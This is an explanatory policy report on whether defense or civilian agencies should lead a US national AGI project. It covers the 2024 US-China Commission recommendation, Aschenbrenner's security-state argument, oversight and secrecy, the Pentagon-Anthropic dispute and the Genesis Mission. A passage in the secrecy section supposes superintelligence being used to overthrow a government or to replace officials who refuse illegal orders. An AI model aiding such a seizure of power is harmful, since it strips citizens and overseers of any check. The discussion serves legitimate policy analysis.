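# Should defense or civilian agencies lead a US national AGI project?

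## What a national AGI project would be, and how the question arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive domains. A national AGI project is a program in which the US government builds such a system, or directs and pays companies to build it. Since 2024, a congressional advisory panel, researchers and commentators have argued over whether the United States should start one and which agency should lead it. A defense-led project would belong to the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) or to an intelligence agency. A civilian-led project would belong to another part of the government, such as the Department of Energy, though its work could still be secret.

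People who call for a national project can have quite different arrangements in mind. The choice of agency matters most for a government laboratory, where federal employees or a contractor on a federal site would train the model. The agency in charge would hire the staff, hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with a copy run it) and decide who had access. Another arrangement is a merger, which would pool the researchers and chips of the frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, in one body under federal direction. The companies might agree to this, or the government might force them.

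The companies would stay separate under federal contracts, and an agency would set goals, pay for the work and check the results. The loosest arrangement is a shared research resource, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), in which the government pays for computing and data and researchers choose their own projects. A shared resource would count as a national AGI project only if an agency steered the research toward AGI.

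### The Commission's recommendation

The idea reached Congress on November 19, 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The US-China Commission is a bipartisan advisory panel that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which made 32 recommendations. It listed ten as the most important, with AGI first.

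The Commission recommends that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". It would also direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX Rating", so that the project has national priority. The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), uses the same wording.

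Multiyear authority is the simpler of the two tools. Congress funds most agencies a year at a time, and a company would want a longer commitment before building a data center for a government customer.

The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government require private suppliers to fill its orders ahead of others. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, orders rated DO take preference over unrated ones, and orders rated DX take preference over both. Orders with the same rating rank equally. Suppose a chipmaker has promised its output to a cloud company, and the Air Force places a DO order for the same chips. If the chipmaker can't deliver both on time, it must fill the Air Force's order first. If an AGI project then places a DX order, that order goes ahead of the Air Force's. The chipmaker must also put the rating on the orders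 it places with its own suppliers, so they have to give those orders the same priority.

A DX rating is valuable because it is rare. According to a guide distributed by NDIA, the defense contractors' trade association, the vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating, and the secretary of defense grants DX to very few programs. The Commission's phrase "artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover chips, power equipment and much else. If the secretary applied the DX rating that widely, many orders would share the top rank, and most weapons programs would drop behind them.

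The Commission did not say which agency should lead the AGI project or what its budget should be. The term "the executive branch" covers every candidate agency, civilian or military. The secretary of defense appears only as the official who assigns the DX rating, which does not make a program military. Apollo had a DX rating from 1962, and NASA, a civilian agency, ran it. Elsewhere in the same list, the Commission did name agencies for specific tasks. It wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to oversee Chinese involvement in US biotechnology companies, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to draw up a supply chain plan for quantum technology.

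The rest of the report doesn't contain a fuller plan either. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through its 793 pages for *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), an article in his newsletter *Obsolete*. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend the project.

The commissioners filled in some of the gaps, though not all in the same way. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. In May 2025 he estimated the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over a period of years (The Washington Times, 2025). Randall Schriver, another commissioner, expected the private sector to lead and wanted the government to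 change how it buys technology. On the day of the report, a third commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave Reuters faster permits for data centers as a more modest example of partnership. In the Reuters story, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), Anna Tong noted that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy.

The commissioners seem to have meant contracts rather than a federal laboratory or a merger. Kuiken compared the plan to the Manhattan Project and Apollo because both relied on contracts with industry. But the Army led the Manhattan Project and a civilian agency led Apollo, so the comparison doesn't help in choosing between defense and civilian leadership.

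Kuiken's cost estimate is also small by industry standards. The China researcher Kyle Chan reported in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, though not all of it on frontier models. Kuiken's upper figure, spread over several years, is less than 5 percent of that one-year total. A program of that size could buy security measures or specialized government systems, but it could not match the companies' infrastructure.

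### First reactions

"China is racing towards AGI," Helberg told Reuters. Lovely's main objection was that the report contains no evidence for this. He argued that a commission with solid evidence would presumably have printed it next to its top recommendation, though he did not claim to know that China was not racing.

The technology chapter supports him. It covers Chinese AI at length, citing an estimated $150 billion or more in state-led semiconductor investment since 2014 and a national plan to build data centers in the west of the country. But these are signs of a broad industrial effort, and the Commission's own sources described China as behind. Alibaba's chairman said Chinese firms were at least two years behind American ones. The Commission also cited a study of 119 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020, in which the largest share went to autonomous vehicles, followed by intelligence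 and surveillance systems. Someone who read only this chapter would conclude that China wanted to lead the world in AI, which is a weaker claim than Helberg's.

Lovely's evidence on the other side is weaker. He relied partly on a 2017 plan from China's State Council, whose targets for 2030 look to him like ordinary industrial growth. A seven-year-old public document is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely added to the article, pointed to more recent testimony from Steve Hsu, a physicist and longtime China hawk. After meeting investors, officials and researchers in China, Hsu had reported little interest there in an AI arms race and a general confidence that China could catch up later. His report is one person's impression, and it predates the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.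 DeepSeek's success changed many people's view of what Chinese companies could do, but it is weaker evidence about whether the Chinese state had made AGI a goal.

Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as references to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These are embarrassing but barely affect the argument. He found a more serious problem in the Commission's definition of AGI. It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard and fall well short of the second. This is a practical problem for a program that runs on contracts, because an agency has to know what it is paying for and when the work is done.

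Commissioners defended the proposal more as a precaution than with evidence about China's plans. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should always assume China might surprise it, and should not count on intelligence agencies for a warning. Helberg had made a similar argument at a Commission hearing in February 2024. "Parity means the West is losing," he said, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that lobbies for domestic producers. On this view, the United States should race whether or not China does, so the missing evidence hardly matters. The reasoning is coherent, but it would support almost any program for almost any technology, and it includes no criterion for when to stop.

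Critics also worried that a US project would start the race it was meant to win. Kuiken replied, according to The Washington Times, that an AI arms race was already under way. Gwern asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. China would presumably then start its own crash program, and Gwern could find no US plan for using that lead. The commissioners' public remarks contain no answer. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejected the race altogether.

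Some of the commissioners had ties to companies with an interest in the outcome. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. The Hoover Institution, where Kuiken is a visiting fellow, lists him as a member of an Anthropic advisory council on national security. These ties don't show that the advice was wrong, but both men were recommending that Congress pay AI companies.

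Congress was under no pressure to respond. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that lawmakers often do not act on the Commission's proposals. A year later, in 2025, the Commission's top recommendation was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, which would bring together tools such as sanctions and export controls, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commissioners again declined to say where in the government the new body should go. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken said this was because the subject is controversial and several congressional committees share jurisdiction over those powers. He has not given that reason for the Commission's silence on who should lead an AGI project, but the same difficulty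 would arise, since any choice of lead agency also favors the committees that oversee it.

AGI came up again in proposals for the annual defense bill. In March 2026, the veterans' organization With Honor drew up a list, *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), that included a requirement for the yearly report on China's military to assess progress toward AGI. Such an assessment would begin to provide the evidence Lovely had looked for 16 months earlier. Another item would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. Both would give the Defense Department work on AGI without requiring it to build an AGI system.

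### From the Manhattan Project to the Department of Energy

Both sides of the argument over which agencies should lead cite the Manhattan Project, because the Army built the atomic bomb and Congress then took the work away from it. A civilian office had organized the early research. The Army Corps of Engineers took over in 1942, and General Leslie Groves ran the project until the end of the war. Contractors did much of the work, but the government owned the plants and the bombs. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory.

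In late 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers hold leading posts in a permanent atomic agency. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act transferred the project to an Atomic Energy Commission with five civilian members, which took charge on January 1, 1947. The commission still enforced strict secrecy and made nuclear weapons, and a liaison committee gave the armed forces a formal channel to it.

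Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A separate agency took over regulation. The weapons work and the laboratories went to an interim energy agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy, which still has them.

Both sides can cite the history of the atomic bomb. Supporters of defense leadership can point out that the Army was in charge while the bomb was being built against a deadline. Supporters of civilian leadership can reply that Congress chose civilians once it had time to decide, and still got the weapons it wanted. How far either lesson applies to AGI depends on whether AGI resembles the bomb, which critics dispute.

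Some of today's candidates descend directly from that arrangement. The Department of Defense spends more on contracts than any other part of the government, and its secretary controls DX ratings. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, and runs the Genesis Mission, a program that applies AI to science. The National Science Foundation funds university research and leads NAIRR. Congress could also create a new agency, as it did in 1946.

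As of December 2026, the United States has no national AGI project, and no agency has the job of leading one. Private companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the leading American models.

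## The case for defense and intelligence leadership, and the accountability objection

The best-known case for putting AGI under the security agencies comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He made it in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, five months before the US-China Commission made its recommendation. His argument starts from military power. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He thinks superintelligence could invent new weapons, break into an enemy's networks and direct drone swarms against its nuclear forces, so a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thinks the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

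The next concern is theft, since a spy who copies a model's weights has the system itself. Aschenbrenner believes that China could easily steal the weights and research secrets of American companies. He doubts that any private firm could hold off Chinese intelligence if the weights became its top target. The government could vet and monitor researchers, move them into rooms built for classified work, and guard the data centers. He thinks the need for security alone justifies a government project. The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye makes a similar argument in the Washington Examiner's *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game*. He writes that the federal government should take over security from the companies because Silicon Valley has little experience of counterespionage.

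Aschenbrenner also wants someone with the authority to make fast decisions. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements are ambiguous, while they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulators who spend years on standards couldn't keep up, and commercial rivalry would push companies to take risks. He also doesn't want a CEO to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He isn't confident that the government would do the job well. His main claim is a prediction that it will step in anyway, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028.

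The security agencies' record of preventing theft is mixed. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed bomb secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union while the Army ran the project. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of classified documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, and a few years later a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that appeared to be the agency's. The argument for putting the security agencies in charge depends on their being much better than AI companies at stopping theft. These cases leave that in doubt, though the companies might well do worse against the same spies.

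Protecting a project is also a different job from leading it, and Congress has already separated the two. According to Lawfare, section 6601 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, while the companies keep their models. Guidance offers much less protection than armed guards and security clearances, but the government could supply those too without taking over the research.

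### Who would be in charge

Only one prominent proposal puts a military officer in charge. It comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, written just before the January 2025 inauguration, proposed a large AGI computing cluster on a military installation in the Washington area. A general would lead the project, and the president's AI czar would oversee it. Officials would be near the AGI applications, and military engineers and quick permits would speed up construction.

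SCSP's model was Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to develop COVID-19 vaccines. It is an odd precedent for military leadership, because the health department and the Pentagon ran it together, with a general as chief operating officer and a former drug company executive as chief adviser, and private firms made the vaccines. SCSP also wanted the cluster to be only one of several parallel projects. It argued that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did, so the country could afford more than one attempt. It left the question of nationalization to the new administration.

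SCSP offered some of the evidence about Chinese intentions that the US-China Commission had left out. It named two research institutes in Beijing that openly aim to build AGI and described them as national programs. The institutes are enough to show official interest, but they don't amount to a crash program.

Aschenbrenner does not name a lead agency. He compares the companies' future relationship with the Defense Department to Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, and expects the AI labs to merge more or less voluntarily. He says the result would be "functionally a project of the national security state", a description that does not specify who would sign the contracts or give the orders.

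Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, is more cautious. Speaking in May 2025, he wanted classified testing of models, stronger security at the companies and faster military adoption of AI (Beall, 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). He raised nationalization only as a contingency, in case AGI development threatened the constitutional order or concentrated too much power, and didn't say which agency would take over. He also wanted a treaty with China, because he thought a race to AGI could only be "survived".

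### What Congress has told the Pentagon to do

So far Congress has asked the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which became law on December 18, 2025, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

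The committee's members are senior defense officials. According to a summary from ETO, the research group that maintains the database, they must write policies for adopting and governing advanced AI and for reducing its risks, and these policies must cover systems that approach AGI. They must also study where the technology is heading and what adversaries are building. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, count the committee among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions. Its duties don't include building AGI or choosing an agency to build it, but Congress has given supporters of a defense-led project nothing closer to what they want.

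### Whether AGI is like a weapon

The case for defense leadership is strongest if AGI resembles the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that it doesn't. They write that the Manhattan Project had one product, while AGI would be a general-purpose technology with uses in medicine, education, business and war, and that the country that used it most widely would gain the most. Neither is hostile to the military. Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Matt Chessen is a former diplomat now at the RAND Corporation.

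They think a secret military project would hinder adoption of AGI, because people avoid technology they distrust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but is still associated with bombs. They prefer Apollo as a model, since it was public and civilian-led. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equal to roughly $100 billion today.

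Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. The government developed it first for war, and private companies built power plants later. Boeing made bombers for the Air Force before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. He expects superintelligence to follow this path, with commercial uses spreading once the most dangerous period is over. But AI has developed in the opposite order. Companies already sell powerful models to the public, so a defense-led project would have to withhold the next ones from customers who already use such models for ordinary work. Chessen and Martell accept that AGI will be critical to defense. Their argument is a reason not to make the military the main customer, but it leaves open who should guard the most capable models.

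Rebecca Gibbons (2026), a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, sees another difference between nuclear weapons and AI in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. A nuclear attack follows from one decision to launch, whereas much of the harm from AI would come later, when people misuse a model that a company has released. She does find the comparison useful in one respect, because the US president alone can order a nuclear launch and the heads of a few companies can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Both arrangements worry the public and some members of Congress.

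The nuclear chain of command, which Aschenbrenner treats as the proven way to control dangerous technology, leaves the final decision to one person, the president. Putting a president rather than a chief executive in charge of AGI therefore doesn't remove the worry that one person has too much power. The president has at least won an election and can be impeached, but how well those checks work depends on whether anyone outside the project can find out what it is doing.

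### Secrecy and oversight

Aschenbrenner admits that the Manhattan Project set a bad example. He writes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about it, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AGI project. He slightly overstates the secrecy, since the War Department told a handful of congressional leaders about the project in 1944 to secure continued funding. But when Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime spending began asking questions in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop.

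Congress has more access now. By law the executive branch must keep the intelligence committees informed, though the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. Members who learn about a secret program can't discuss it with their constituents or with outside experts who lack clearances, and voters can't hold officials accountable for decisions kept secret from them.

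Courts can act only if someone sues. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the NSA intercept foreigners' communications. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they couldn't show that the agency had intercepted their own communications, which only the government could have confirmed and which was secret. A person harmed by a classified AI system could face the same obstacle.

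Scientists outside the government would lose access as well. They often discover flaws in commercial models by using them, then publish what they find. An agency could give some of them clearances, but it would decide whom to admit and what they could say afterward.

Domestic surveillance is the risk with the longest record. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for more than a decade. After Snowden revealed the program in 2013, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized it. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the agency acknowledged buying some of Americans' internet records without warrants. One practical limit on surveillance is that analysts can read only a small part of what such an agency holds. An AGI system could remove that limit by reading all of it.

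Civil liberties groups made a related complaint about the Biden administration's October 2024 rules for AI in national security. The ACLU said the rules left national security agencies to police themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the agencies would make AI less transparent and accountable. Neither group was discussing a national AGI project, but a defense-led one would give the same agencies a much more powerful system.

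The danger that a few officials could control the system follows from Aschenbrenner's reasoning. He warns that the head of a private lab might use superintelligence to overthrow the government. He notes in a footnote that the lab head wouldn't need employees to cooperate, because AI would be doing most of their work. Yet he trusts the government partly because generals refuse illegal orders. If AI did most of the military's work too, a president or a project director would need fewer generals to agree.

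Supporters of secret programs can reply that a system for overseeing them already exists. Congress created the intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigators found that the agencies had spied on Americans. Committee members hear classified testimony and help set budgets, and the agencies have inspectors general with security clearances. None of these officials oversees a private company when it trains a model.

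The phone records program is a fair test of that reply because the committees knew about it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew the answer was false but couldn't say so without revealing classified information. Congress ended the bulk program in 2015, two years after the leak. Inspectors general also have less job security than they appear to. President Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate them. The Department of Energy's inspector general was among those fired, so a civilian project would have faced the same problem.

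### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought openly over who sets the limits on military use of AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. This account comes from a federal appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

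Hegseth responded on March 3 by formally declaring Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The legal basis for the designation was a 2018 law that Congress passed amid concern about Chinese and Russian technology in federal networks. Anthropic challenged the designation in the appeals court in Washington, and a parallel one in a federal court in California.

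The two courts disagreed. In late August the California judge ruled that the Pentagon could point to no credible threat and had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing the administration's position, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the exclusion 2-1, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

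Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

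Supporters of defense leadership can fairly say that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. A demand for "any lawful use" still leaves the law as a limit. But the law may allow much of what Anthropic's contract banned. Agencies can already buy Americans' data without a warrant, and Congress wrote most surveillance law before machines could analyze everything the agencies collect.

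The courts did at least examine the dispute in public. They could do so because Anthropic was a separate company, with its own contract terms and a reason to sue. In a government AGI laboratory, the same disagreement would be between officials and their staff, and outsiders might never hear of it.

### Minab and the pause in code-breaking research

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by November 26. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the military's Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Amodei has said he doesn't know what role, if any, Claude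 played.

The intelligence agencies' influence over AI research became public in December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

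The statement didn't mention a pause, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. The story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, also said the agency was considering tighter rules, which might require industry researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

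This episode is the defense side's best recent evidence. The NSA is the country's main code-breaking agency, and the companies brought it a problem it understood. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption emergency. The secret held for months, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their switch to safer encryption by several years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work.

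VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials handled the encryption findings. If his account is right, a security agency already has some say over which models reach the public, and outsiders cannot see what standards it applies.

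Outsiders can't check much about the cryptography findings either. The joint statement names no affected algorithm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that on December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but said in a notice issued the same day with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A bank deciding how fast to replace its systems would want to know which statement was more accurate.

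The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. An agency that sees every new weakness first can exploit it instead of getting it fixed. In this case, the NSA acted as a defender would and urged everyone to move to stronger encryption.

Aschenbrenner predicted that a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities, such as hacking critical systems, would help push the US government into a merged national project. The encryption findings came fairly close to such a demonstration, but the government asked the companies to stop one line of research and left them in charge of their models.

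## The case for civilian leadership: the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation

The Department of Energy is the strongest civilian candidate to lead an AGI project because it already runs both secret work and open science. Three of its laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the department. Many of the laboratories' staff hold security clearances and also publish in ordinary journals.

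The Department of Energy owns machines and data that an AI company would struggle to buy. Its supercomputers Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan ranked among the fastest in the world when they opened, and its particle accelerators and X-ray sources produce measurements that exist nowhere else. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives an example of what such data can lead to. Brookhaven National Laboratory began a collection of protein structures that grew into the Protein Data Bank, and AlphaFold, the AI model that won its developers a Nobel Prize, was trained on it.

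Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory made the case for the laboratories to the Senate energy committee in September 2023, and Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, argued for the department in a 2024 paper. The laboratories have since gained some experience with frontier models. In 2024 Anthropic let the NNSA test whether Claude would reveal nuclear weapons secrets. The company could hardly test this alone, because most of its staff are not allowed to know the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for the three weapons laboratories to use. Both cases suggest that the department can handle a powerful model built by someone else, but they are not evidence that it could build one itself.

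The department's security record is also flawed. In 1999, amid fears that China had stolen warhead designs, a presidential panel led by former senator Warren Rudman reviewed the laboratories and titled its report *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. Congress responded that year by creating the NNSA. The laboratories probably still protect secrets better than a typical software company does, but the risk of theft isn't a clear reason to prefer either them or the Pentagon.

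Their larger weakness is in AI itself. IFP notes that private companies often have more computing power, talent and money than federal researchers, and suggests that the department might do better as a coordinator than as a leader.

### Executive Order 14363

President Trump gave the Department of Energy a national AI program, the Genesis Mission, in an order he signed on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it never mentions AGI. The program's purpose is to speed up scientific discovery by applying AI to problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

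Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, complained that people discussing the mission were sometimes "overly centric on the AI" and forgot that it was "AI for something", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). A fact sheet from November 2026, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), describes the order as a plan to harness "Super Intelligence", but the order itself refers only to AI. The new label can mislead, because the projects under it are still scientific ones.

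The order splits leadership between the Department of Energy and the White House. The secretary of energy, Chris Wright, is responsible for carrying out the mission within his department. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. In practice, Gil has the staff and the computers, while Kratsios can issue guidance on the mission's purpose. If they disagreed, the president would presumably have to decide, so even a civilian AGI project organized this way would leave the hardest decisions to the White House.

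The mission centers on the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to link the department's supercomputers and commercial cloud services with federal datasets, specialized AI models, AI agents and robotic laboratories. A chemist might ask an agent to propose new battery materials, simulate the best candidates on a supercomputer and have a robotic laboratory make one of them. The results would then be used to refine the model. The order also calls for computing that can support "large-scale model training", so the platform could in principle be used to train a general model.

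Wright had 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges for the mission to work on and 90 days to identify the available computing. Within 120 days, he had to pick the first datasets and models and plan how to add more, and within 240 days he had to review the government's robotic laboratories. By the last deadline, at 270 days (August 21, 2026), he was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

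An AGI project could borrow many of the order's security rules. The order requires the platform to meet federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains. Outside partners must follow export controls and strict rules on access to data and models, and the department must vet everyone who uses the system. FedScoop reported that lawmakers at a December 2025 hearing asked what would happen if adversaries reverse-engineered the mission's models.

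The department and the company Arcee AI have since announced Genesis-Science-1, the department's first open-weight model for research, as part of a larger open models program (Department of Energy, 2026). Open weights make sense for a tool that the department wants every laboratory to adopt, but they would defeat the purpose of a project whose supporters' main fear is that China will steal the weights.

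The mission has two other limits as a model for AGI. The order provides no funding, and several of its duties apply only "subject to available appropriations". It also requires the secretary to report every year to the president, through the science adviser and the budget director, on the platform's progress, scientific results and partnerships, but does not require him to send the report to Congress or publish it. Lawmakers can still question Gil in public, as the House Science Committee did in December 2025, and they control the budget. Those are advantages over a classified program, but they come from Congress's ordinary powers, not from the order.

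### The first year of the Genesis Mission

Within a month, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed agreements with the department. Gil said in an interview for *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) that the mission's consortium had about 70 members by November 2026. Their pledges rose from $800 million in July to $2.5 billion in November.

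Much of this is not cash. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, October 2026) describes contributions of software and computing credits from companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A credit can cost a company much less to supply than its stated value, so $2.5 billion probably overstates what the companies have given up.

Researchers were just as keen, sending the department more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks after it offered $293 million in March 2026. In July it chose 278 projects. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest, worth $60 million over three years, aims to make nuclear plants cheaper and faster to build. A second round in October brought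 the total to 297 and included 12 bigger projects worth $159 million, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

One of the program's projects will simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day. Others will design enzymes, run particle accelerators or build microchips that survive in space. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) lists a $30 million award to Argonne for "self-improving AI models" among the first $320 million of spending. This is the item that sounds most like AGI research, but the models are for science and engineering. A related $150 million from Congress went mainly toward cleaning up scientific data so that models can learn from it.

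The department demonstrated the platform on July 22, a month before the deadline. After several delays and false starts, the audience in Washington saw a pre-recorded video, and some people were a little disappointed, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video showed how users from different institutions would sign in once, choose a commercial AI model and connect it to the department's data and simulation tools. The order also asked for a working capability on at least one of the challenges. It is less clear whether Wright met that requirement, because FedScoop's account is mostly about how people would get access.

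The platform also shows how much the department depends on the frontier AI companies. Its users reach the most capable models through a gateway, much as any other large customer would. The department did bring a new supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge in less than a year, which is fast for a federal agency. But Genesis has so far made the department better at using frontier AI, and an AGI project would require it to develop frontier AI itself.

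It is too early to say whether the mission is on track to meet its goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. After one year, most of the available numbers are counts of projects, partners and pledges. IFP advised the department to pick fewer problems, since the Manhattan Project had one goal and Genesis had 26, but the list has since grown to 33.

### Who pays for it

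Congress has been less enthusiastic than the companies. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the department and a 15 percent cut to the Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research. The House Appropriations Committee instead proposed a 1 percent increase for the Office of Science, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026).

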